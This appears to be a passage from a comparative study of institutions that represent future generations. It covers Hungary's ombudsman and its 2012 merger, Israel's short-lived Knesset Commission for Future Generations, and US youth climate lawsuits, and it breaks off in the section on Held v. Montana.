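Fülöp's office handled about 200 substantial complaints a year from citizens and campaign groups, he recalled in the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Interview with new trustee Dr. Sándor Fülöp* (2016). His staff established the facts and the law, consulted the people involved and, he said, found a satisfactory solution in most individual cases. The office also proposed legislation, much of which the government accepted at least in part, and studied new subjects such as alternative ways to measure social development. This is Fülöp's own assessment, and he gave no figures for outcomes.

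When the interviewer asked how all this represented people not yet born, Fülöp called the office's approach "more pragmatic than philosophical". He thought local communities knew their own environmental problems best, and that open discussion would expose selfish and short-sighted plans. He also believed people today are more responsible for the near future than for the distant future, because later generations will share responsibility for what comes after them.

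Complaints from living neighbours can also protect future people, but only against harm that somebody has noticed. An ombudsman can go further by acting without waiting for a complaint, as Sólyom wanted him to be free to do.

Fülöp's best-documented intervention of that kind concerned Hungary's new constitution. Fidesz, Viktor Orbán's party, won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and wrote the Fundamental Law, which parliament adopted in 2011. Fülöp asked the drafters to state several environmental principles explicitly, including precaution, prevention, polluter pays, and non-derogation, which forbids the state to reduce existing environmental protection. He also wanted the text to mention the interests of future generations.

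On the principles he mostly failed. The drafters included a duty to repair environmental damage or pay for its repair, but none of the principles by name. On future generations he got much of what he wanted:

- The preamble accepts responsibility for "our descendants" and promises to protect the living conditions of future generations.
- Article P makes natural resources and cultural artefacts the "common heritage of the nation". The state and everyone else must preserve them for future generations. The article specifically lists farmland, forests, water and biodiversity.
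- Article 38 requires those who manage state property to take account of the needs of future generations.

Krajnyák considers this part of the proposal a clear success. Fülöp asked for such wording and the drafters adopted it, but they may have wanted it anyway, since a nationalist party had its own reasons to write about the nation's heritage. The preamble calls the constitution a covenant between Hungarians past, present and future, and the official gazette, Magyar Közlöny, reprinted it unchanged in June 2026. The wording also centres on Hungary, although most of the people Hungary's greenhouse gas emissions will harm live elsewhere.

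### The merger of 2012

Article 30 of the same constitution replaced the separate ombudsmen with a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights and two deputies, one for future generations and one for national minorities. Act CXI of 2011 set out the details, and both took effect on 1 January 2012.

Fülöp had opposed the change while the constitution was still in draft. He argued that environmental cases involve transport, energy, planning and rural development as well as law, and that a specialist working under a general ombudsman would struggle to analyse them properly. He also argued that the merger would reduce the existing level of protection. In the 2016 interview he recalled an attempt to abolish the office completely. Hundreds of campaign groups, along with religious organisations and some politicians, defended it, which led to the creation of the deputy's post. Their support is probably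 why Hungary still has an ombudsman for future generations, although the office lost its independence.

Fülöp then asked the Constitutional Court to review the merger. By the time the court dealt with the case, the new Commissioner for Fundamental Rights had become his legal successor and could decide whether to continue it. The Commissioner, whose office the merger had created, chose not to. The court rejected the motion in June 2012 without deciding whether Fülöp was right. He resigned that year because of the changes, according to *The Role of the Ombudsman*, an account by the merged office (AJBH).

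The data protection commissioner lost his post in the same reform, and in 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Hungary had replaced him unlawfully. EU law protects the independence of data protection authorities but has no such rule for people who represent future generations.

Krajnyák points out that the government's official explanation of Article 30 gave no reason for such a large change. Supporters argued that a growing number of ombudsmen would interpret rights differently and come into conflict. Lux, in *Analysis of the Performance of the Hungarian Ombudsman Related to Children's Rights*, adds that many European countries already had a single office, and that combining the offices improved transparency and efficiency and cut costs. But in hindsight, she writes, the merger was clearly part of the government's efforts to centralise power. These explanations could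 both be true, since a single ombudsman can be cheaper and more consistent but also easier for a government with a two-thirds majority to control, because it only has to choose one person.

### The powers before and after

The merger took away some powers, made others depend on the Commissioner and widened the range of subjects the deputy could consider.

| | Commissioner, 2008 to 2011 | Deputy, since 2012 |
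|---|---|---|
| Position | Independent ombudsman | Deputy to the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights |
| Nomination | By the President | By the Commissioner |
| Election | Two-thirds of parliament | Two-thirds of parliament |
| Main task | Protect the right to a healthy environment | Protect the interests of future generations |
| Investigations | Could open and run his own | Can propose them to the Commissioner and take part |
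| Constitutional Court | Could apply directly | Can propose that the Commissioner apply |
| Illegal polluters | Could call on them to stop | No equivalent power |
| Other courts | Could sue polluters | Cannot sue, but can initiate intervention in administrative cases on the environment |
| Plans affecting future generations | Gave the official opinion | The Commissioner gives it |
| New laws | Could propose them | Can propose them |
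| National sustainable development strategy | No specific task | Monitors how the government carries it out |

Fülöp had rarely sued polluters, so the loss of that power probably changed little in practice. The deputy must also ask the Commissioner before investigating a public body or challenging a law, which matters more because those were the main ways to pressure the government. He can still warn the public directly, and he sees all the relevant documents in the proceedings he joins.

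Debisso and Szabó defend the new arrangement, arguing that the wider task allows the deputy to consider state debt, education or health care. They concede that he could act on it fully only once the post was more firmly established. A Commissioner who refuses to open an investigation proposed by the deputy must explain why in his annual report to parliament, but Debisso and Szabó reported that none had refused as of 2021.

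That record may reflect good cooperation, or it may mean that deputies avoided proposing anything a Commissioner would reject. Kinga Debisso and Marcel Szabó are also not neutral, since Debisso was a political adviser at the Ministry of Justice and Szabó succeeded Fülöp and held the deputy's post until 2016. But Fülöp, who had resigned over the merger, also said in 2016 that the deputy's work continued his own. He was more worried that environmental authorities had lost resources and some of their independence, and that environmental groups faced a hostile political climate. A deputy who relies on publicity needs such groups to act on his warnings.

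### Szabó, Bándi and the Constitutional Court

Parliament elected Szabó in October 2012. The following summer, the town of Ózd shut off several public standpipes because some poor families had not paid their debts. Szabó and the Commissioner published a non-binding joint report arguing that everyone has a right to a minimum amount of drinking water, whether or not they can pay. They also linked this right to the need to protect water for future generations, but the immediate beneficiaries would have been Ózd's poorest residents.

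Szabó also set up an international network of similar institutions in 2014. He left in 2016 to become a judge on the Constitutional Court. Daily News Hungary's *Environmental lawyer Bandi elected as green ombudsman* reports that MPs chose Gyula Bándi as his successor by 178 votes to 5. MPs re-elected him in December 2022 with 163 votes in favour, according to AJBH's *Dr. Gyula Bándi re-elected as Deputy-Commissioner for Future Generations* (2022). He may have won such large majorities either because he was broadly respected or because no party had much reason to fear the post.

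The deputies' clearest influence has been on the Constitutional Court, which had developed an unusually demanding environmental rule long before the merger. In 1994 it held that the state may reduce existing legal protection of the environment only if the reduction is proportionate and strictly necessary to protect another constitutional right or principle. Fülöp had wanted this principle, known as non-derogation, in the constitution.

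The rule makes some breaches much easier to identify. A Hungarian judge can compare a new law with the one it replaces, ask whether it protects the environment less well, and then ask whether the government has a sufficient reason. A Welsh judge who had to decide whether a council was doing enough for future generations would have no obvious starting point. But the rule works best against backsliding, because a government that never protected something has no protection to reduce.

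In 2015 the court said that changes to the institutions protecting nature could themselves lower the level of protection. Fülöp had made a similar argument against the merger, but by 2015 his office had been gone for three years.

The court first relied heavily on a submission from Bándi and the Commissioner in an October 2017 ruling on the sale of land in Natura 2000, the European Union's network of protected natural sites. It held that selling such land without a legal guarantee of its preservation violated Article P. It added that biodiversity deserves protection for its own sake as well as for its usefulness to people.

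The most important of these cases came a year later. Hungary's parliament had approved rules that would have allowed people to drill wells and pump groundwater without limit. Well owners would have benefited immediately, but depleted or polluted groundwater would have harmed many people, including future generations. Bándi wrote a submission opposing the rules. The President of the Republic, who can petition the Constitutional Court himself, cited Bándi's arguments in his petition. The Hungarian Academy of Sciences and various professional and civil organisations also supported the challenge.

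The court ruled in September 2018 that the rules were unconstitutional. Groundwater belongs to the state and is part of the nation's common heritage, so the state has to preserve it for future generations. Unlimited drilling would have reduced its existing protection, contrary to the principle of non-derogation and the right to a healthy environment. The judges also relied on the precautionary principle, under which the state should guard against serious damage even if it is not certain to occur. They treated this principle as a constitutional requirement that protects future generations, although the drafters of the 2011 constitution had rejected Fülöp's request to include it.

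Krajnyák says that the decision cited Bándi's submission, so he clearly influenced the reasoning, but it is less clear that he changed the result. The President brought the case, scientists agreed with him, and the court already had a strong rule against reducing environmental protection. Szabó, Bándi's predecessor, was by then one of the judges. Bándi could not have brought the case himself, so he needed someone with standing to adopt his arguments, which the President was willing to do in 2018.

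The court extended Article P to the climate in June 2025, when it struck down section 3(1) of Hungary's Climate Act. Bándi drew attention to the court's reasoning in the AJBH statement *A jövő nemzedékek szószólójának közleménye az Alkotmánybíróság klímatörvénnyel kapcsolatos 5/2025. (VI. 30.)*. The judges held that the state could not preserve the nation's natural heritage without protecting the climate it depends on. The ruling gives future Hungarians some constitutional protection against weak climate laws, even though Article P does not mention the climate.

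### The weakness of the parent office

The deputy needs the Commissioner's agreement to challenge a law, and critics increasingly doubted whether the Commissioner would challenge the government on anything. Ákos Kozma, who had previous links with Orbán, became Commissioner in September 2019. Lux found that no Commissioner had asked the Constitutional Court to rule on children's rights since 2014, although protecting them is one of the office's special responsibilities.

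In June 2021 a committee of the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions, which assesses whether such bodies are independent, recommended downgrading the office from A to B status. It found that the Commissioner had not spoken out effectively on several subjects, including refugees, LGBTI people, judicial independence and politically sensitive constitutional cases. Kozma asked to postpone an interview in March 2022 at which he could have responded, then declined three alternative dates, and the downgrade became final.

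*The last piece of the puzzle*, a 2024 assessment by the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, describes the 2012 merger as an early step in Fidesz's takeover of institutions that could check the government. Parliament later also merged a specialised police complaints board (in 2020) and the Equal Treatment Authority (in 2021) into the Commissioner's office. The committee argues that giving one organisation so many tasks left each with less attention and fewer resources.

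It gives an example from the office's work on preventing torture. The rules required Kozma to meet a group of outside advisers at least twice a year so that they could influence his plans. In 2020 he scheduled the two meetings for 10 and 11 December.

The Helsinki Committee examined torture prevention, equal treatment and police complaints, but did not assess the deputy for future generations. Environmental cases may also have been easier for the office to take up than disputes over migration or the courts. The rulings of 2017 and 2018 show that the deputy could still be useful under a Fidesz government, although both came before Kozma's appointment. The committee's assessment is stronger evidence about the deputy's superior, whose approval he needs, than about the deputy's own work.

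### After the 2026 election

Kozma left in 2025 to become a judge on the Constitutional Court. Sándor Palota's *Head of State nominates new ombudsman*, an announcement by the presidential office, names former constitutional judge Imre Juhász as the candidate to replace him. Parliament's justice committee endorsed Juhász on 22 September 2025 (Az Országgyűlés Igazságügyi Bizottsága, 2025). Bándi remained deputy, and that December he called for better protection of urban soil in a public statement (AJBH, *A jövő nemzedékek szószólójának közleménye a talaj világnapja alkalmából*, 2025). The six-year term that parliament gave him in 2022 would run until December 2028.

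Fidesz lost power on 12 April 2026. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats (Wahl 2026, *Hungary*), giving it the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution. Magyar called on senior officials who owed their positions to Fidesz to resign.

On 13 July parliament passed the constitution's seventeenth amendment, which removed the President, changed how the country chooses its leading judges and included an announcement that a new constitution would follow. The provisions that took effect in July (Országgyűlés, *Magyarország Alaptörvényének tizenhetedik módosítása*, 2026) did not change Article 30, so they neither restored the independent commissioner of 2008 nor abolished the deputy. Other provisions were due to take effect on 1 October.

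The new government has reason to reconsider the Commissioner's role. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026), those who could ask the Constitutional Court to review laws under Fidesz included a quarter of MPs, the president of the supreme court, the chief prosecutor and the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. It said that none of the three officials had acted as a counterweight to the government. Bándi's own route to the court was through the Commissioner.

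Magyar's government has promised broad consultation on the new constitution. Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*, reports warnings from human rights groups that ending the President's term through a special amendment sets a precedent for removing other officials. A deputy whose post rests on the constitution has little protection against a party with enough votes to rewrite it, as Fülöp's case showed in 2012. The new President will serve until the next constitution takes effect, or for at most five years. The drafters of that constitution will have to decide whether to keep Article P, on which the groundwater ruling depended, and whether the representative of future generations should again be able to go to court without asking a superior.

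## Israel's Commission for Future Generations

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001, six years before Hungary passed its law and fourteen years before Wales did. Its only commissioner was Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge. He worked inside parliament, where he could comment on bills before members voted and ask committees to give him time to do so. When his five-year term ended in 2006, the Speaker did not appoint a successor. The office stopped operating, although the law establishing it was still in force in November 2010.

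### An office inside parliament

The idea for the commission came from Yosef Lapid, who led the secular liberal party Shinui. He wanted a separate body that ministers would have to consult before issuing regulations of special interest to future generations. Kopča (2024), in *The Success and Failure of Institutions for Future Generations*, reports that the governing coalition accepted only a weaker version, which confined the commission to parliament's own work. In March 2001 that version became a new chapter of the Knesset Law, which governs parliamentary procedure.

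The law's sponsors argued in its explanatory notes that politicians deal with what concerns their voters now and leave the rest as "the problem of another government or another Knesset". They gave the example of the millennium bug, a fault in how computers stored dates, which they thought earlier attention might have prevented. An introductory paper by the Knesset Commission for Future Generations (2016) includes an English translation of the law and notes. The World Future Council put the paper online long after the commission had closed.

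The law covered twelve subjects, including the environment, schools, health care, the economy, population change, building, science and technology. A parliamentary committee could add others. Defence and foreign affairs, which dominate Israeli politics, were not on the list. Kopča writes that Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan compared several such institutions and found that only Israel's had to consider risks from new technology.

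A committee of three members of parliament and three academics recommended candidates, and the Speaker chose one with the approval of parliament's House Committee. Candidates could not have been active in party politics in the previous two years. The Speaker could remove the commissioner only for misconduct, permanent incapacity or a serious criminal conviction, but the commissioner depended on the Speaker for reappointment after five years.

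Shoham had been legal adviser to the committee that prepared the law, so he knew how bills moved through parliament. He said his office had six posts, including his own, and cost 2.3 million shekels, according to the minutes of an October 2006 meeting of the Knesset's House Committee (*פרוטוקול מס' 45 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת*).

### How the power of delay worked

The commissioner could hold up a bill through the procedure for consulting him, though no clause in the law expressly gave him that power. Parliament's staff had to send him every bill. If he thought one particularly relevant to future generations, he told the Speaker, who told the chair of the committee handling it. The chair then had to invite him to the debate and agree on its timing with him, allowing him "reasonable time", which the law did not define, to collect data and prepare an opinion.

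A summary of his opinion then went to the full parliament with the bill, but members could ignore it. According to the commission's paper, the committee could avoid a written opinion by agreeing on changes to the bill with the commissioner in advance. This gave him bargaining power, because a chair in a hurry could save time by accepting an amendment.

The commissioner's power to delay a bill mattered most when the government faced a close deadline. If he needed three weeks to study a bill that the government had a year to pass, the wait would hardly matter. If the deadline was two weeks away, the government would have to persuade him to work faster, change the bill, or proceed and risk breaking parliament's rules. Israel's parliament dissolves automatically if it fails to pass a budget within three months of the start of the financial year, so a short delay in March could threaten the government's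 survival.

Shoham told the House Committee that he had often disagreed with the coalition's leaders, especially on the budget. He wanted a multi-year budget and more thought for the future in the Arrangements Law, a package of economic measures that governments pass alongside the budget. He did not mention ever formally delaying a budget. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes him as saying that "uncomfortable delays" risked "drawing antagonism from all sides", so he rarely used his power to delay, and when he did, he used it informally and behind the scenes.

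The World Future Council has described this as an informal veto over legislation, according to NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations (2001-2006) (NCFG)*, a directory entry on the office. That seems too strong, because the commissioner could only postpone a vote that the government expected to win. The description is also hard to check, since minutes contain little evidence of threats made quietly.

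His right to information was simpler. He could demand documents from any body that the State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor, could inspect, including ministries, local authorities and state companies. A minister could withhold material that might endanger security, foreign relations or public safety, but had to release any harmless part. Shoham could ask for information at any time, unlike the Welsh commissioner, who can require it only during a Section 20 review.

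### Pensions, railways and the coast

Shoham later told parliament that in his five years he had intervened on 273 matters, 93 of them bills, and produced 145 position papers and opinions, along with 73 recommendations on legislation. Kopča describes the 93 as bills that the commission initiated, but Shoham said he intervened in them. He usually accepted a bill's aim and asked for changes.

Pensions were a good test of whether Shoham would defend future people against present ones. Israel's pension funds had run into deficit because their managers had misjudged long-term trends. Shoham joined the steering committee that drew up a new mandatory pension law, and he said his office had started the parliamentary move to raise the retirement age. Working longer burdens people who can vote, while many of those who would otherwise have inherited the deficit were children or not yet born. But the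 deficit already existed, so the government had its own reasons to act.

Shoham said his office had ensured that the property of Israel Railways would go towards developing the railway. He called the dispute a very big battle, over 45 billion shekels. Governments are tempted to spend the proceeds of public land on more immediate needs, and the people who would use the trains decades later cannot object.

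The commission also worked on a law to protect the Mediterranean coast. Nira Lamay Rachlevsky, the former deputy commissioner, told Kopča that the commission got the law's first section to describe the coastline as the property of the public and future generations. People who swim and walk there today also benefit from this, so the wording was probably easier to win than a later retirement age.

Shoham examined the environmental effects of free-trade agreements between Europe and Mediterranean countries, and wanted a law requiring the government to assess their effect on sustainability before signing them. Such a law would not have helped anyone enforce an agreement after Israel had signed it.

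Most of these claims come from Shoham and his deputy, and they do not show what parliament would have done without the commission. But they are more specific than a count of position papers, and the railway and pension cases involved large sums.

### The empty post

Shoham's term was due to end in November 2006. Under the law, the Speaker was to appoint the next commissioner at least thirty days before that, if possible. When the House Committee met on 30 October, Speaker Dalia Itzik had not begun the process. Shelly Yachimovich, a Labour member, said parliament was already breaking the law. Itzik disputed her dates and said she wanted to move the work elsewhere.

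The committee was considering a request from Avigdor Itzhaki, the chairman of the governing coalition, to skip the usual waiting period for a bill abolishing the commission. He said the principle of protecting future generations was right but the office was inefficient. He argued that once parliament had appointed another commissioner, it could not change anything for five years. He promised a better arrangement would follow quickly.

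No new commissioner was appointed. The law allowed a staff member to exercise the commissioner's powers while the post was vacant, but the office still stopped operating. Rachlevsky recalled that a petition asking the Supreme Court to require an appointment did not lead to one either.

Four years later Yariv Levin and Moshe Gafni proposed another bill to abolish the post. Gafni pointed out that parliament was ignoring its own law and concluded that it should repeal the law. The Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 127 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת* (2010), the minutes of the House Committee meeting on 23 November, records a vote of four to one to send the bill to its first reading.

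Accounts that date the abolition to 2006 or 2007 refer to the end of the commission's work; formal repeal came later. By 2013 Teschner, a researcher at parliament's information centre, was explaining that members had abolished the commission because they objected to its cost and felt it had too much authority to interfere in their work.

### Cost, resentment and missing allies

Itzhaki said parliament's budget for the following year included 5 million shekels for the commission, more than twice Shoham's figure. Itzik called the cost intolerable and objected to the salaries and the spending on outside consultants. She thought parliament's lawyers and researchers could do the same work. Shoham answered that neither group was allowed to take a position on a bill, and that parliament could appoint someone else at a lower salary. Rachlevsky later called the cost an excuse. The cost may help explain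 why Itzik left the post empty, but it doesn't explain the repeal well, since there was no commissioner to pay in 2010.

Most of the complaints members made about the commission in October 2006 were that it was useless. Itzik said she had never received a single paper from it. David Azoulay, who had chaired the Interior Committee, said he had hardly used it. Even Yachimovich, who defended the commission, thought its main problem was a complete lack of authority. Members who resented the commission's power would probably have complained about it then, when their memories were fresh. Members may have been reluctant to admit in public that an official had forced them to wait, but these would be strange complaints to make about an office with a veto.

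By 2010 opponents objected to the commissioner's public standing. Levin was happy to receive forecasts from parliament's researchers, but he did not want an official telling him what was best for future generations. He said he could reject the advice but would then enter the public argument at a disadvantage, even though he had been elected and the commissioner had not. He compared this to arguing with the oracle at Delphi. Gafni complained that legal advisers, the State Comptroller and the Supreme Court already watched everything members did. He also disliked the Hebrew title, *natziv*, which reminded him of the British high commissioners who once ruled the country.

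Shoham told the committee he would not mind losing the clause that had led to complaints about delay. Environmental groups and the national student union also offered a compromise with narrower powers. Levin rejected both, and said the groups' plan, which included a public council to guide the commissioner, was much worse than the existing law. If delay had been his main grievance, Levin could have removed the clause and kept the rest of the law.

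The third explanation is that the commission had too few organised supporters. It had some by 2010, when the post had been empty for four years. Naor Yerushalmi, who ran an umbrella organisation for environmental groups, told the committee that future generations had no lobbyist. His organisation and the student union were leading a campaign by dozens of groups. In Hungary, by contrast, campaigners had defended an ombudsman who was still in office, and saved a deputy's post. Itzik could close the Israeli commission in practice without winning a vote, by not appointing anyone.

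The commission was also losing its supporters in parliament. The law's six sponsors all came from Shinui, which lost every seat in the 2006 election. Itzik said that one of them, Avraham Poraz, had told her the commission was a failure. Some environmentalists also thought they no longer needed it. Rachel Adatto, who worked on environmental issues in parliament, supported repeal because Israel now had a strong environment ministry and green groups that attended committee meetings. Her argument was reasonable for pollution, but no equivalent movement represented the people who would inherit the pension system.

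Shoham attributed the attempt to close the office to the change of prime minister and Speaker in 2006, and to people whose interests his work had damaged. Rachlevsky mentioned business groups and politicians who disliked the publicity Shoham received. Neither is a neutral witness, but the timing supports their accounts. New leaders with no attachment to the commission took office just as the law required them to make an appointment, and few voters would have noticed that they did not make one.

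### Israel as a warning to Wales

Two academics cited Israel in their evidence to the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee to argue that a powerful office might not last. Their argument has some support, since Shoham knew that delaying bills made enemies and Teschner gave excessive authority as one reason for the commission's abolition. Hungary is a less clear example. Its commissioner could sue polluters and lost his independence in 2012, but that reform merged all the ombudsmen, whatever their powers.

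One case is not enough to separate the effect of the delay power from the effects of the Israeli commission's other features and circumstances. The commission worked among the politicians it criticised, its head was often in the news, and its founders lost their seats just before his term expired. Weak bodies can also be short-lived. New Zealand's Commission for the Future, which had only an advisory role, lasted from 1977 to 1982. Levin's complaint would also apply to the present Welsh commissioner, who cannot delay anything but publishes opinions that ministers may find awkward.

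The case gives better evidence about appointments. Shoham could delay a government bill, but the Speaker could end his office by leaving the post vacant, and the law provided no effective remedy. A rule keeping a commissioner in post until a successor arrived would have made the office harder to end this way, without giving it more power over legislation.

Rachlevsky told Kopča that members had proposed reviving the commission in every parliament since. The Knesset's *הצעת חוק נציבות הדורות הבאים, התשפ"ב–2021* (2021), a bill to create a new commission, had sponsors from several parties. Naama Lazimi's later bill, the Knesset's *הצעת חוק הגנה על זכויות הדורות הבאים, התשפ"ג–2023* (2023), seems designed to answer Levin. It would set up a council whose head could describe the possible consequences of a government action but not take a position for or against it.

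## Young people's climate cases in the United States

A parliament can leave a commissioner's post empty, as Israel's did, but it can't as easily stop people from going to court. Our Children's Trust, a non-profit law firm, was helping more than 180 young people in 17 climate cases, most of them in the United States, according to its *2025 Impact Report* (2025). The three main federal cases failed without a trial because judges held that the plaintiffs lacked standing. Young people did better in Montana, where the state constitution protects the environment for future generations and the plaintiffs could point to a particular law that violated it.

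### The test for standing

The US Constitution allows federal courts to decide only "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court takes this to mean that someone who merely disapproves of a policy can't challenge it in court. The Ninth Circuit's *Juliana v. United States* (2020), a ruling by the federal appeal court for the western states, sets out what a plaintiff has to show:

- Injury: the plaintiff has suffered a concrete and personal harm, or soon will.
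- Causation: the defendant's conduct helped to cause that harm, through a chain of events that is not too speculative.
- Redress: a favourable ruling would probably relieve the harm, and the court has the power to make it.

A farmer whose well a factory has poisoned can usually show the injury, causation and redress that federal courts require, because he has lost his water, chemical tests point to the factory, and a judge can order it to stop. Someone who will be born in 2090 and inherit the farm has not been harmed yet. Children alive today can often show that climate change has already hurt them, but the emissions responsible come from all over the world, and no American judge can order other countries to cut theirs.

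### Juliana v. United States

In August 2015, 21 people aged 8 to 19 filed a lawsuit in Oregon against President Obama and many federal agencies. Earth Guardians, a group of young environmental campaigners, and the climate scientist James Hansen, acting as guardian for "future generations", joined them as plaintiffs. They argued that the government had known for more than fifty years that fossil fuels were destabilising the climate, but kept leasing public land for drilling and subsidising production.

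The plaintiffs claimed a constitutional right to a climate that can sustain human life. The US Constitution does not mention the climate or the environment, so they derived this right mainly from the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. They wanted the court to order a national plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions and remove excess carbon dioxide from the air.

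In *Juliana v. United States of America*, Judge Ann Aiken (2016) allowed a group of young people to proceed with their case against the government. One plaintiff, a thirteen-year-old from Louisiana, had stepped out of bed into ankle-deep water, and by the end of the day sewage was running through her home. Others described asthma made worse by wildfires and heat damage to a family's hazelnut orchard. The government objected that climate change affects everyone, but Aiken answered that a concrete injury counts even if many people share it. On causation, she distinguished an earlier case about five oil refineries that produced under 6 per cent of one state's emissions, because the young people's case concerned the emissions of the whole country, which they said had produced more than a quarter of the world's carbon dioxide since 1751.

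Three trade associations for manufacturers and oil companies had joined the case to oppose it. In 2017, a judge pressed them to say whether they would dispute that humans were changing the climate, and they withdrew before answering (Aiken, 2018, *Juliana, et al v United States of America, et al*). The government had accepted most of the science by then, so the main dispute was over what a court could do about climate change.

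The government appealed before the trial. In January 2020 the three appeal judges agreed that the plaintiffs had enough evidence of injury and causation to continue. One plaintiff said a water shortage had forced her to leave her home on the Navajo Reservation. As for causation, about a quarter of the fossil fuels extracted in the United States come from federal land and waters, where nobody can drill without the government's permission.

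But two of the three judges held that no court could provide redress. A declaration that the government was violating the Constitution would not by itself protect anyone's home. Ending the leases and subsidies would not be enough either, because the plaintiffs' own experts said the country had to transform its whole energy system. The remaining option was the national plan, but a judge would have to decide whether it was adequate and supervise it for decades, which would mean ruling on matters such as how fast to switch to renewable energy. The majority thought those choices belonged to elected politicians.

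They reached this conclusion "reluctantly", and told the plaintiffs to take their case to Congress, the president or the voters. Most of the plaintiffs had been too young to vote when they sued, and people not yet born cannot vote. In Dai's model, a group without votes has no influence in electoral politics.

The third judge, Josephine Staton, compared the government to one that shuts down its defences as an asteroid approaches. She argued that the Constitution, which promises liberty to "our Posterity" as well as to the living, does not allow a government to wilfully destroy the country. In her view even a partial or temporary delay would count as redress, because the damage will be irreversible once warming passes a certain point. Courts had also managed complicated orders to desegregate schools and reform state prisons.

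Staton made a good case that a partial remedy would help, but her constitutional principle did not meet another part of the test for standing, the requirement of a personal injury. The majority replied that the collapse of the republic would injure all citizens equally, so nobody could show such an injury. On this view, a flooded home counts as an injury no matter how many homes flood, but the loss of the country does not. That makes it very hard to sue over a catastrophe on behalf of everyone who would have lived after it.

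The plaintiffs then dropped their request for the national plan and asked mainly for a declaration. Aiken ruled in 2023 that this version could go to trial, but the Ninth Circuit ordered its dismissal in 2024. In March 2025 the Supreme Court refused without comment to revive the case. Claims Journal reported that administrations of both parties had urged dismissal. Fifteen of the plaintiffs have since taken their complaint to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights.

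### What became of the claim for future generations

Future generations were listed as plaintiffs through Hansen, their guardian, but no court decided whether they could sue. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Mandamus* (2018), which asked the Supreme Court to intervene, described him as "purporting to represent" them. The Ninth Circuit considered only the living plaintiffs' injuries, since a case can proceed if one plaintiff has a concrete injury.

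The claim came closest to a decision in 2018. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked Aiken to treat "posterity" as a suspect class, a group for which courts review unequal treatment by the government especially strictly. They defined posterity as people not yet born and children too young to vote. If Aiken had agreed, the government would have needed a very strong justification for putting present economic advantage ahead of preventing future harm.

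Aiken refused, although she had sided with the plaintiffs on most other points. Higher courts had already held that age is not a suspect classification, including in a dispute about which teenagers could enter a dance hall. She added that she would not have set a new precedent even without those rulings.

Her reasoning fits children better than the unborn, who have no age. By grouping the two together, the lawyers had allowed a court to reject a claim for future generations using cases about teenagers. Neither of the federal cases that failed in 2026 listed future generations as a plaintiff.

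### Genesis B. v. EPA

Eighteen children from California sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in December 2023, during the Biden administration (Clark, 2026, *9th Circuit rejects youth climate lawsuit against EPA*). After a judge dismissed their first complaint for lack of redress, they rewrote it to challenge discounting, the practice of giving future costs and benefits less weight than present ones.

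Federal guidance generally recommended a discount rate of 2 per cent a year. At that rate, a million dollars of damage fifty years from now counts as about 370,000 dollars today, so a regulation that would prevent the damage but cost 500,000 dollars now would be judged not worth the money. The children argued that this discriminated against them, since they would live to see more of the damage than adults would.

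In April 2026 Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *G.B. v. USEPA*, the case's official title, rejected the claim for a unanimous panel of the Ninth Circuit. The children's arguments failed on all three parts of the test:

- Injury: they had not shown unconstitutional discrimination. Children also buy things today, so a preference for present consumption favours them as well as adults. A policy that happens to hurt them more is not discriminatory unless the government intended that.
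- Causation: the government accepted that climate change had injured at least one of them, but they could not trace future harm to discounting. They had to assume that the EPA would consider a new rule on greenhouse gases, discount its benefits and then rely on the result.
- Redress: a declaration against discounting would not relieve their injuries. The Ninth Circuit had already reached that conclusion about a declaration in *Juliana*, and the panel had to follow it.

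The Trump administration's hostility to climate regulation made causation harder to prove. In 2025 it told the EPA to consider greenhouse gas emissions, and to put a monetary value on their effects, only where the law required it. The children therefore could not show that the agency was about to write a climate rule, let alone that it would discount the rule's benefits.

The EPA's guidelines acknowledge that environmental policy affects "future generations without a voice in the current policy process". Smith pointed out that the children and their experts sometimes seemed to confuse future generations with children. He had found no authority for grouping the two, but did not need to decide whether it mattered. His argument that children are consumers too wouldn't apply to people not yet born, because they buy nothing today. Future generations would still have had to overcome the problems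 with causation and redress, and to show an injury despite not yet existing.

### Lighthiser v. Trump

In *Lighthiser v. Trump*, 22 plaintiffs argued that three executive orders from 2025 violated their rights to life and liberty. The orders promoted fossil fuels, including coal, and declared a national energy emergency. University College Cork's *Lighthiser v. Trump* records that Montana, 18 other states and a US territory applied to join the case on the government's side.

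At a two-day hearing in Montana in September 2025, young people described wildfire smoke, flooding and evacuations. According to Our Children's Trust, the judge accepted that climate change was harming them and that the orders were making it worse. He still dismissed the case in October for lack of standing.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 2 June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Defeats Youth in Climate Change Suit on Energy Policy* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the plaintiffs "can only speculate" that the orders caused the agency actions they complained about. The case therefore failed on causation, although the young people had testified live about their injuries.

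The three federal defeats leave future plaintiffs with a dilemma. In *Juliana*, the plaintiffs blamed fifty years of policy, which made causation plausible but put any effective remedy beyond a court's power. In *Genesis* and *Lighthiser*, the plaintiffs challenged specific documents that a judge might have set aside, but too many uncertain decisions separated those documents from the injuries.

A challenge to a finished regulation might avoid the problem, because the challengers would not have to guess whether the agency will act. Barry and Tigre (2026) report in *Climate Litigation Updates (May 29, 2026)* that young people have asked an appeal court in Washington to suspend the EPA's repeal of its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles.

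### Held v. Montana

Montana's constitution gives everyone a right to a clean and healthful environment, and requires the state to maintain and improve that environment "for present and future generations". In *Held v. Montana*, 16 plaintiffs, aged 2 to 18 when the case began, used that right to challenge part of the state's environmental review law.

State agencies carry out these reviews for projects such as coal mines and power plants. The legislature had barred them from considering greenhouse gas emissions, so an agency could study the dust from a coal mine but not the warming its coal would cause. Green Amendments For The Generations' *Held v. State of Montana* quotes an earlier version of the limit, which excluded effects that were "regional, national, or global in nature".

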